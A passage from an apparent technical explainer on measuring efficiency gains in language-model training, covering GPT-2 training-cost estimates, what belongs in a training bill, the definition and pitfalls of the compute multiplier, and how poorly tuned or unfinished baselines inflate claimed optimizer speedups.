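GPT-2 shows how much the choice of unit matters. Karpathy estimates that training the largest version, a 1.5-billion-parameter model OpenAI released in 2019, took 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. OpenAI didn't publish the cost, and the estimate relies on a Reddit thread and a page describing the model. The $73 run slightly beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combined measure from 22 benchmarks. The cost therefore fell about 590-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year for seven years. Karpathy attributes the drop to better chips, software, algorithms and data.

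Gundlach broke down an earlier part of the fall in cost. In 2024 Karpathy matched GPT-2's accuracy on one benchmark, HellaSwag, for $672. Starting from a higher estimate of $50,000 for the original, Gundlach attributed a factor of about 10 to cheaper hardware and a factor of 3 to using fewer operations, which together would bring the cost to $1,667. Gundlach attributed the remaining factor of about 2.5 (Gundlach gives 2.25) to better utilization and other gains that don't reduce the number of operations.

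The factor for hardware is probably too high. Gundlach divided each chip's peak speed by its rental price, but for the H100 used a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second, which assumes that half the parameters are zeros. With the ordinary peak of 989 trillion, operations became about 5.5 times cheaper, which raises the factor left for utilization to 4.5.

The same method works for the whole fall to $73, but it requires guessing how many times GPT-2 passed through its training text, which OpenAI didn't report. Gundlach cites estimates from 12 to 100 but settled on 10, which gives roughly the 100 billion tokens that Karpathy has cited. Epoch AI's database of models uses 20. The table shows what each guess implies.

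| Passes through the text | Operations in 2019 (FLOP) | Utilization in 2019 | Cheaper hardware | Fewer operations | Better utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 × 10²⁰ | 11% | 6.3× | 21× | 4.5× |
| 20 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 24% | 6.3× | 44× | 2.1× |

The factors in each row multiply to about 590. The chips, hours and prices fix that total, so a higher guess for GPT-2's operations moves part of the gain from utilization to fewer operations. Gundlach rejected the guess of 20 passes because it implied that utilization had fallen since 2019, but with the lower peak speed, the same guess implies that utilization roughly doubled. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar split, with factors of 6 for hardware, 2.5 for faster code, and 40 (5 × 8) for algorithms and data combined. Its author calls this a quick plausibility check.

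On either guess, the saving in operations was the largest factor in the fall in cost since 2019, but it outweighs the other two combined only if GPT-2 made 20 passes. This result applies to benchmark scores, and the saving at a fixed loss on ordinary web text could be smaller. Karpathy trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text, and Gundlach warns that such text may resemble HellaSwag's questions more closely than GPT-2's training data did.

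METR (2026), in an April analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun, cites two estimates of efficiency gains that use different units. Gundlach's estimate of about 75-fold matches the fall in dollar cost from $50,000 to $672, which includes the effect of cheaper chips and ends in 2024. The researcher Parker Whitfill's much larger estimate, 707-fold since 2019, measures the reduction in wall-clock time on fixed hardware, so it excludes cheaper chips but includes faster code and lower-precision arithmetic.

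Whitfill's total also appears to include the speedrun, in which contestants had cut training time 31-fold by March 2026. Removing that leaves about 23-fold for the years before the contest. Dividing Gundlach's 75 by the 5.5-fold hardware gain leaves about 14-fold for roughly the same period. These figures differ by less than twofold, which could easily come from the uncertainty about GPT-2 or from model size, since the speedrun uses the smallest version. For operations alone, METR notes that the two researchers agree on a gain of about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year.

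### What belongs in the bill

These figures describe a single successful run, and the work leading up to it can cost far more. Karpathy tested many ideas on a smaller model that trains in about five minutes. At $24 an hour for the machine, each test costs $2, so 37 of them cost as much as the final run. Some settings that worked best in small models didn't transfer to larger ones, so he also had to test at full size.

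The best-known cost figure that covers only the final training run is the one for DeepSeek-V3. In its technical report of December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The report states that this excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. People who quoted the figure as the cost of developing the model left out that qualification. The figure is an estimate of what someone who already knew how to train the model would pay to rent the chips.

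The price of a final training run excludes experiments and unreleased models, which can cost a leading company more than its final runs do. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, most of it on research and development, and that only a minority of the research compute went into the final training runs of released models. If other developers are similar, the price of a final run is less than half of what the model cost in research compute.

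Staff time is missing too. In a July study of the NanoGPT speedrun, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. By March 2026 the record run took 1.43 minutes, which costs about 57 cents at Karpathy's rate. A 1% saving on that would take over 400,000 runs to repay the labour. The same saving would be worth about $56,000 on a single run as expensive as DeepSeek-V3's, provided the improvement worked at that scale. Whether an efficiency gain repays the labour of finding it therefore depends mostly on how many runs use it and how large those runs are.

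This suggests that if others can reuse the settings found by a tuning search, only a share of the resources used in the search should count toward each later run. If every new model needs its own search, the full search should count as part of the method in every comparison. Failed runs should also count if the method caused them by making training unstable, but not if the cause was unrelated, such as a faulty cable.

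Distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", is harder to account for. Epoch AI repeats the often-quoted claim that DistilBERT, a 2019 student of the language model BERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. The 3% appears to be a ratio of chip-hours, and to compare DistilBERT with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that took more compute to train, instead of with BERT itself. The DistilBERT paper reports about 90 hours on eight V100 GPUs (720 chip-hours) for DistilBERT and a day on 1,024 V100s (24,576 chip-hours) for RoBERTa, which puts DistilBERT's total at about 2.9% of RoBERTa's.

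Even if the figure were exact, it would leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Including that would bring the total to 103% of the original compute, so distilling a single student would save nothing in training. If ten students shared one teacher, each would account for 13%. The 3% figure is right for someone who can download the teacher free instead of training it. Epoch AI notes that estimates of software progress usually count only the small model's compute and therefore record a large gain. It also notes that distillation doesn't let a developer reach higher capabilities with the largest budget it has already used, while a better architecture might.

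Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, raises the same problem because that model takes compute to train and about 2N operations per token to run. Reinforcement learning adds generation within the run itself. The model uses about 2N operations for each token of a practice attempt and about 6N more for each token it learns from. Discarded attempts still use 2N operations per token. A 6ND estimate based on pretraining tokens includes none of these operations.

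The omission made little difference for DeepSeek-V3, because the training that followed pretraining and an extra stage on longer texts took only about 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours. It matters more for models that learn to reason through long reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, developers publish too little about the compute used after pretraining for anyone to establish a reliable trend.

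### Matching the unit to the question

Operations are the best unit for deciding whether one training method is more efficient than another, and for tracking progress over years in which chips and prices change. The count should cover everything that differs between the methods, including any teacher model or tuning that only one of them needs. Timing both methods on the same chips is a useful check, because it shows whether the method that uses fewer operations also takes less time.

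An engineer choosing code for a particular machine should measure wall-clock time on that machine. For environmental questions, metered energy is more informative than carbon for comparing methods, while carbon is better for deciding where to run them. Parameter count is useful mainly for checking whether a model fits in memory.

Money is the natural unit for judging who can afford to train a model, but which costs to count depends on the trainer's goal. A university copying a published recipe needs to know the price of the final run, while a company developing a new one needs to know the cost of the whole project. Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting every available measure and limiting efficiency claims to the tested setup. This is easy to do if the team records operations, chip type and running time from the start, since readers can work out most of the other units from these.

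## The compute multiplier: definition and calculation

An operation count measures the compute used in one run. Comparing two methods also requires knowing what each achieves with that compute, and the compute multiplier combines both in one number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function f of the compute budget. If an old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, and a new method reaches the same level with C/f(C), then the multiplier at that budget is f(C). For example, if the old method uses 10²¹ FLOP and the new one needs 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to match it, the multiplier is 4.

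A "method" here means everything about a training run except the amount of compute. It includes the architecture, the optimizer and the split between model size and data. The definition uses a function, f, because the saving may depend on the size of the run, and a single published multiplier is a measurement of f at one point.

### Where the measure came from

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare ways of improving a model after pretraining, such as letting it use a calculator or prompting it to reason step by step. These techniques help on different tests, and it is hard to say whether five extra points in mathematics are worth more than five in coding. So they converted each improvement into the extra training compute that would have produced it, and called the result the compute-equivalent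 gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the improvement, and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C that does have the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to do equally well.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Hernandez and Brown had already compared how many operations different networks needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Davidson and colleagues turned that kind of comparison into a general unit.

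Their calculation takes the new method's budget and finds the larger budget the old method would need to match it, whereas the definition with f takes the old method's budget and finds the smaller budget the new one would need. The two multipliers are equal if f is constant, but otherwise they can differ widely. Suppose f is 4 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 10 at 10²¹. If the old method gets 10²⁰ FLOP, the new one matches it with a quarter of that, so the multiplier is 4. If the new method gets 10²⁰ FLOP, it matches the old one at 10²¹, so the multiplier is 10. A paper could report either figure as "the multiplier at 10²⁰ FLOP", depending on which method had that budget.

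Davidson and colleagues specify that every model compared should be compute-optimal. DeepMind's Gopher was not compute-optimal, since according to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model of about 16 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens would match its predicted loss with about a quarter of the compute. Someone who measured a new architecture against Gopher would therefore credit the architecture with a factor of about 4 that came from a better split of compute between parameters and training tokens.

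The third step often cannot be carried out exactly because nobody has trained models with the old method at enough budgets. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they could often give only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain at more than 20 times. Some of that gain may come from other differences between the two models.

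### Fixing the target or fixing the budget

In a target-matched comparison, researchers choose a level of performance and record how much compute each method needs to reach it. The multiplier is the ratio of those amounts. Gundlach and colleagues used this comparison to test changes to a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Replacing GeLU with SwiGLU, a newer formula for a step inside each layer, gave a multiplier of 1.17. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes the same approach with a small GPT-2 of about 165 million parameters.

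The target loss must be one that every method can reach, so the weakest method limits the choice. Gundlach and colleagues used a loss of 5.3 because it was the lowest that every version of their model reached. That loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, far worse than that of any useful language model, so their multipliers describe very early progress down the loss curve.

In a budget-matched comparison, researchers give both methods the same compute and compare the results. This is easier to plan because they know in advance when each run will end. It also shows a developer with a fixed number of chips which method produces the better model. But the result is a difference in loss, and a difference of 0.02 looks small until researchers calculate how much compute the old method would need to close it.

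### From a loss gap to a multiplier

The conversion uses the old method's scaling law. Let the reducible loss be the part above the irreducible loss E, and suppose that for the old method it falls as a power of compute:

L − E = K × C^−a

K is a constant and a is the exponent. At the same budget, the new method cuts the reducible loss by a fraction d, leaving (1 − d) × K × C^−a. The old method reaches that level at some larger budget C′, where

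K × C′^−a = (1 − d) × K × C^−a

Dividing both sides by K × C^−a gives (C′/C)^−a = 1 − d, and therefore

multiplier = C′/C = (1 − d)^(−1/a)

If the new method cuts the reducible loss by the same fraction at every budget, the multiplier is constant. The table gives the multiplier for three published exponents: about 0.05 (Kaplan and colleagues), 0.093 (Gundlach and colleagues) and 0.154 (Hoffmann and colleagues).

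| Cut in reducible loss | a = 0.05 | a = 0.093 | a = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.22 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| 3% | 1.84 | 1.39 | 1.22 |
| 10% | 8.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

For small cuts in loss, the multiplier is roughly 1 + d/a. Because a is so small, dividing by it magnifies the cut and any measurement error equally. If a researcher measures a 1% cut but the true cut could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, then at a = 0.05 the multiplier could be anywhere from 1.11 to 1.35. A difference in loss that most people would dismiss as noise can therefore make a modest efficiency gain appear or disappear.

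An exponent has to be used with the E it was fitted with. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their power law to the whole loss, with no floor, so with their exponent d is a fraction of the total loss. For the 124-million-parameter model, which has a predicted loss of 3.06, a 1% cut in total loss is about 0.03. Only 1.37 of that loss is reducible under the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, so the same 0.03 is a 2.2% cut in reducible loss. The multiplier is 1.22 with the Kaplan exponent and 1.16 with the Hoffmann exponent. Much of the disagreement in the table's first row therefore disappears if each exponent is used with its own E.

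The same drop in loss gives a larger multiplier for a better model. With a = 0.154, a drop of 0.01 from a loss of 3.06 gives a multiplier of about 1.05. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.94, of which only 0.25 is reducible, so the same drop gives about 1.3. The estimate of E therefore also matters much more for large models. Gundlach and colleagues list published estimates from 1.68 to 2.01, which differ partly because E depends on the text. Their own total changed little when they varied E from 1.6 to 2.2, but they trained models of at most 29 million parameters, whose losses were far above E. For a model like Chinchilla, raising E from 1.69 to 1.8 would nearly halve the reducible loss.

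A compute multiplier is much more reliable when it comes from runs near the budget of interest, because extrapolation magnifies the effect of errors in the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, the networks that were standard for language before 2017. They fitted exponents of 0.093 and 0.067 to small runs, extended the curves to 2023 budgets of about 10²² FLOP, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold from all the changes they considered. When they varied the gap between the two exponents by 25%, or about 0.0065, and kept the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, the estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

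### Loss as the target

Loss is a convenient target for these calculations because it changes smoothly and follows a known scaling law. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, since developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Its main drawback is that its value depends on the tokenizer and the test text.

Researchers can remove most of the tokenizer's effect by reporting bits per byte:

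bits per byte = loss per token / (0.693 × average bytes per token)

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, and dividing by it converts the loss to bits. Suppose one model has a loss of 3.00 with tokens that average 4.5 bytes, and another has a loss of 3.25 with tokens that average 5 bytes. The first needs 0.96 bits per byte and the second 0.94, so the second is the better predictor despite its higher loss per token. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase reported a concern that the company's published losses might not correct for the change.

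Bits per byte can't correct for a different test text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) point out that held-out text is usually a mixture of many kinds of language, and *Paloma* measures the fit to 546 of them separately. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not their heights. A multiplier is easier to compare than a loss because it is a ratio of two amounts of compute, but a method that helps mostly with code will still have a larger multiplier on OpenAI's codebase than on ordinary web pages.

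A model can also be much better or worse than its loss suggests. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any test text containing a Z, because it assigns that letter zero probability. They add that it is unclear how to treat companies that change the training objective, for instance by training a model to predict several tokens at once.

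The divergence between loss and benchmark performance can be partly measured. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov corrected the losses for tokenizer differences and fitted benchmark performance to each base model's loss and the finished model's release date. Among models with the same loss, performance still rose over time, about half as fast as it did among the best open models overall. A multiplier with loss as its target would miss this improvement. But some of the improvement may come from spending more compute on training after pretraining, or on longer reasoning when the model runs, rather than from greater efficiency.

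### Benchmarks as the target

Benchmark scores are closer to what users care about, but they are a poor way to measure efficiency gains. If a model gets 70% right on a test of 1,000 questions, its score has a standard error of about 1.4 points from chance alone. If ten times the compute raises the score by 10 points, an error of 1.4 points corresponds to about 40% more compute. Benchmarks also fail to distinguish between models when the questions are far too easy or far too hard for them. GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

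Developers can also train for a benchmark, deliberately or by choosing text that resembles it. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* derives a multiplier of over 10 from the HellaSwag scores of three model families. This estimate excludes distillation and synthetic data, but Gundlach's warning about training text that resembles HellaSwag applies here too.

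The multiplier for one technique can vary widely between benchmarks. InstructGPT was an early OpenAI model trained on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this training gave a multiplier of over 3,900 for following instructions and over 130 on some other language tests, but no gain on many more. None of these figures measures the technique's overall value. Extra pretraining compute tends to help with almost everything, so a multiplier of 130 on one test is worth much less than 130 times the compute.

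### Joining benchmarks into one scale

One remedy is to combine many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They give each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and predict the score from

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point.

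Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then used a program to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. The method can compare two models tested on different benchmarks because other models, tested on both, link them. It can therefore compare an early model that failed every hard benchmark with a recent one that was not tested on the easy ones.

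The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions the same, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a fairly easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which imply WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%. The public index rescales these values to larger numbers. On that index, Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147, with a 90% confidence interval of about 145 to 149.

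To get from capability to compute, Ho and colleagues looked at families of models trained with one recipe at several sizes. Within a family, capability rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

A better method has a higher b. If it raises capability by g at the same compute, the old method needs e^(g/k) times as much compute to match it. The constant k plays the same role here as the exponent a does for loss, and the multiplier is again sensitive to its value. Only three model families had enough data to estimate k, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. Their values were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168. A gain of 0.3, about the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, gives a multiplier of 6 with the average k, 4.5 with the highest and 12 with the lowest.

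The index is much less sensitive to the quirks of any one test, but it assumes that a single number can describe a model. Claude models do better than it predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks, and splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight. Training compute is often missing too, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* mentions how little compute data exists for closed models, especially recent ones. The index is a reasonable target for comparing whole generations of models, but loss is far more precise for testing one change to a training method, where the multiplier may be 1.1.

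### Hard cases

The definition doesn't fit some improvements well, such as those that reach a target the old method can't reach at any budget. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model trained on 10 billion tokens can't get below a loss of 2.34, however large it is. If a new method reaches 2.30 with the same text, enlarging the old model will never match it. Gundlach and colleagues treat f as undefined in such cases. It makes sense to report the multiplier at the best level both methods reached, and to add that only the new method went further. If the old method could reach the target but nobody has trained it with enough compute to do so, a lower bound such as "more than 20" is accurate.

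A distilled model's multiplier depends on how the count treats its teacher, so Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their compute estimates.

A method can also use more compute in training to save compute later. By the same formula, a model half the size of the 16-billion-parameter model would also match Gopher's predicted loss if trained on about 3.2 trillion tokens. This takes 21% more training compute than the larger model, so the multiplier is 0.83. But the smaller model needs half as many operations for each token it processes in use, so after about 1.6 trillion tokens it has saved as much compute as the extra training used.

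A training multiplier can overstate the benefit of a method that saves training compute but takes more compute to run. Davidson and colleagues describe a system that generates 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and uses a second model to pick the best. Its multiplier is over 26, and the extra training takes only about 0.05% of the original compute, but each answer takes about 200 times as much compute to produce. A training multiplier is a fair summary only if the two methods take about the same compute to run. Otherwise, the compute needed to run them should be reported beside it.

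Stability is harder to express as a multiplier. Large runs sometimes fail because the loss suddenly shoots up and doesn't recover. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used an optimizer called MuonClip to train on 15.5 trillion tokens without any such spikes. A change that only prevents failures has a multiplier of 1 in small runs that wouldn't have failed anyway. If large runs with the old method fail half the time, always near the end, the developer will need two attempts on average. The new method's multiplier is then about 2 if the compute total includes failed runs and 1 if it doesn't. If every large run with the old method fails, the multiplier is undefined. Gundlach and colleagues encountered a version of this problem with SGD, an older optimizer. With small batches of text, SGD needed 1.67 times as much compute as the newer AdamW, but they found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer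 with SGD at batch sizes above 128. Comparing the two optimizers only in settings where both work therefore understates what AdamW made possible.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Catch-up progress is the fall in the cost of reaching a level of performance that an earlier model reached. Karpathy's $73 run, which matched a model from 2019, is an example. Frontier progress is getting a better result from the largest budgets than previous methods would have.

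A better optimizer may help both with matching existing models and with building stronger ones, but some improvements help mainly with catching up. A developer who follows can train on a stronger model's answers, copy published settings and avoid approaches that failed. The developer of the strongest model has none of these options for the level it is trying to reach. A large fall in the compute needed to match last year's best model is therefore weak evidence that next year's best model will benefit equally.

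Catch-up progress is also easier to measure. The earlier model exists, so its performance is known and researchers can estimate the compute it used. At the frontier, they have to estimate how much compute the old method would have needed to match a result it never produced. Often nobody has run the old method at such a large budget, so they have to extend a fitted curve to a range where small errors in the exponent have the largest effect. Researchers also need the new model's training compute. Cotra and Denain plotted the losses of OpenAI's models against their release dates, but such a plot can't separate the effect of better methods from that of larger budgets.

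Ho and colleagues estimated yearly progress using two series of models, one with the highest capability at release and the other with the highest b, meaning the most capability for their compute. The second series gave a central estimate about 50% higher than the first, though the ranges overlapped widely. Part of the difference may be a selection effect, since choosing the models that look most efficient also favours those with lucky benchmark scores or underestimated compute. The first series is more relevant for forecasting the strongest models. Neither directly measures catch-up progress, which would require fixing one capability level and finding the model that reached it with the least compute each year.

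## Fair comparison: tuned baselines, complete schedules and repeated runs

The formulas for a compute multiplier assume that researchers ran the old method as carefully as the new one. If they didn't, the multiplier also includes whatever the old method lost through bad settings, an unfinished run or bad luck. Much of the evidence concerns optimizers, because researchers can replace one without changing the model or the data. They usually compare a new optimizer with AdamW, which has long been the standard for language models.

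### How a false speedup arises

Researchers choose an optimizer's settings, called hyperparameters, before the run starts. The most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Researchers normally raise it over the first steps (warmup) and later lower it towards zero (decay). A model usually reaches its best loss only when the decay is complete.

Suppose a new optimizer is exactly as good as AdamW for each training token. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model of 124 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens should reach a loss of 3.06 with either. The inventor then makes three mistakes:

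1. The inventor tunes the new optimizer carefully but copies AdamW's learning rate from an older paper about a different model. AdamW's loss rises to 3.09.
2. The copied schedule is meant for a longer run, so AdamW's learning rate is still high when the comparison ends. Its loss is now 3.12.
3. The inventor trains the new optimizer with several random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial parameters and the order of the data, and reports only the best result, 3.055.

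| Mistakes so far | AdamW's loss | New optimizer's loss | Apparent multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.060 | 3.060 | 1.00 |
| poorly tuned baseline | 3.090 | 3.060 | 1.18 |
| and an unfinished schedule | 3.120 | 3.060 | 1.41 |
| and a lucky seed | 3.120 | 3.055 | 1.46 |

The increases in loss are invented, but the multipliers follow from the formula. They show how many times more tokens the poorly configured AdamW run would need to close the gap.

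Uncounted overhead can make the claim even less accurate. If each step of the new optimizer takes 10% longer, its true multiplier in running time is 1/1.1, or 0.91, so the inventor would report a speedup of 1.46 for a method that is slower than the old one. *AdamW or Muon?*, a blog post by lucaslingle, avoids this problem by adjusting the number of steps for Muon, the newer optimizer, so that both runs take the same time.

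The result can also depend on when two optimizers are compared. Their loss curves can cross several times during learning-rate decay, so an author who compares them partway through can choose a moment when the new one is ahead.

Tuning a baseline properly takes a lot of work. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings that a strong AdamW baseline should tune, and asks for comparable tuning budgets. *OLion* (2026) instead compares its new optimizer with rivals at their recommended default settings, and presents this as a way to ensure a fair comparison. But one optimizer's defaults may suit the test conditions better than another's, so a difference in results could come from the settings rather than the method.

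A small gap between two methods may come from random variation between runs, so comparisons also need repeated runs. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) compared AdamW and Muon for fine-tuning, with three seeds each. Muon had the higher benchmark average in five of six settings with openly available models, but for the Qwen models the differences were small relative to the variation between seeds.

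### Letting the baseline finish

Researchers can compare a new method against an unfinished schedule by accident. Suppose the new method skips some of the model's layers, so that a step takes 0.8 seconds instead of 1. Both methods train for 10,000 steps of a million tokens each. The new method finishes after 8,000 seconds with a loss of 3.10. By then the baseline has completed 8,000 steps and its loss is, say, 3.15, so the new method seems to be ahead. But according to the formula, the baseline would also have reached 3.10 in that time if its schedule had been planned for 8,000 steps, so the new method saved nothing.

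Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, found this error in several of the papers whose methods they re-tested. They examined six methods:

- Layer stacking trains a shallow model and then copies its layers to make a deeper one, while layer dropping skips layers at random.
- Selective backprop and RHO loss try to pick the most informative training examples.
- Lion and Sophia are optimizers.

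"No Train No Gain" used each method it tested to train BERT or T5, two older language models, for 6, 12 or 24 hours on a single GPU. In every run, the learning rate finished its decay exactly when the time ran out. To compare runs on different machines, the paper measured the time per step on one reference machine and multiplied it by the number of steps.

Most of the gains disappeared. On a test of following written instructions, T5 with layer stacking led the baseline 38.9 to 34.2 after 6 hours but trailed it 38.9 to 39.5 after 24 hours. Neither way of picking examples beat the baseline's validation loss on any of three datasets. With BERT, Lion averaged 71.4 on a set of language tests after 24 hours, compared with 77.9 for the baseline. Its 6-hour average was 62.0 with a standard deviation of 13.7 over three seeds, so a single run could have made it look either almost competitive or much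 worse than the baseline.

These runs were short and used small models, so they don't rule out gains at larger budgets. A re-test can also be unfair to the new method if it tunes that method too little. A later study tuned Lion more thoroughly, for a different kind of language model, and found it at most 5% slower than AdamW, so Kaddour and colleagues' result may partly reflect the settings they used for Lion.

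### Tuning every optimizer separately

That later study was *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025). Inventors of new optimizers had mostly claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. Several had used the same baseline, which applied GPT-3's training settings to a model of about 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate made this baseline up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as most of the claimed gains.

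They tested 11 optimizers, including AdamW, on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained on one to eight times the compute-optimal amount of text, which they took to be 20 tokens per parameter. For the smaller models, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. In one example, a longer warmup and a smaller batch (the amount of text processed in each step) lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. Training on roughly 15% more text would lower the loss by the same amount, according to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues.

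Repeating a full search for each optimizer at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so Wen and colleagues identified the settings whose best values changed with scale and extrapolated those values from smaller models. To check this, they ran one full search for AdamW at the largest size, and the extrapolated settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The fastest, including Muon, Soap and Kron, treat a layer's parameters as a matrix instead of adjusting each number separately. They were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW in models of up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size, Muon averaged 66.98 over ten benchmarks and AdamW 67.15, so Muon's small improvement in loss did not visibly improve its scores. The speedups also measure savings in tokens, not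 time. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that good code keeps the overhead of matrix methods below 10%, but an overhead close to 10% would cancel a 1.1-times speedup.

Giving every optimizer the same settings would also have been unfair, because weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, worked best at about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. The ranking also changed with training length. Muon was best on shorter runs, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times the compute-optimal amount of text.

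*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), a parallel study, ranked the optimizers AdEMAMix and Mars ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues, whose ranking differed, attribute much of the disagreement to batch size. The other study did its most thorough tuning with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000. AdEMAMix and Mars smooth out random variation between batches, which helps more when batches are small. Wen and colleagues suggest that the batch sizes reflect the hardware each group had.

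### Whether the gain shrinks with size

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute the finding that the gain shrinks. They tuned each optimizer on a model of 190 million parameters and used scaling rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for larger ones. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo then stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers left the settings unchanged as the models grew, the advantage quickly vanished. Using a scaling rule that works well for AdamW reduced Muon's gain to below 1.1 times at the largest size. Halving or doubling the settings chosen for the larger models never improved the result. However, the paper's operation count leaves out the optimizer's own calculations.

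*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, supports part of this explanation. It again found a gain of only about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. The gain rose to 20–30% when the researchers replaced weight decay with Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix and of its updates constant. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. But the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, which is the practice the first paper criticised.

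In these re-tests, the gain for models of around a billion parameters was between 1.1 and 1.4, well short of 2. The re-tests also show that the rule for choosing settings at each size is part of the method. Someone who adopts Muon but keeps AdamW's scaling rule may get almost none of the benefit.

Keller Jordan, who introduced Muon, thinks that whether an optimizer works is unrelated to whether someone has published good-looking results for it. "I only trust speedruns," Jordan says, as quoted by the blogger varunneal. In an open contest, rivals also have a reason to make older methods perform as well as they can.

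### Writing fairness into the rules

AlgoPerf is a contest for training algorithms in general. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced it, hoping to end a "cycle of hype and abandonment" in which new algorithms attract attention and then disappear. The engineering consortium MLCommons runs the contest. In the first round, each entry had to train eight models to fixed targets on a machine with eight V100 GPUs. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* gives the targets and time limits:

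| Task | Model | Target | Time limit (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict ad clicks | DLRM | loss of 0.124 | 2.1 |
| Reconstruct MRI scans | U-Net | similarity of 0.724 | 2.5 |
| Classify images | ResNet-50 | 22.6% errors | 17.5 |
| Classify images | Vision Transformer | 22.7% errors | 21.5 |
| Transcribe speech | Conformer | 8.6% word errors | 17.0 |
| Transcribe speech | DeepSpeech | 12.0% word errors | 15.4 |
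| Predict molecular properties | graph network | average precision of 0.281 | 5.1 |
| Translate text | Transformer | BLEU score of 30.8 | 13.4 |

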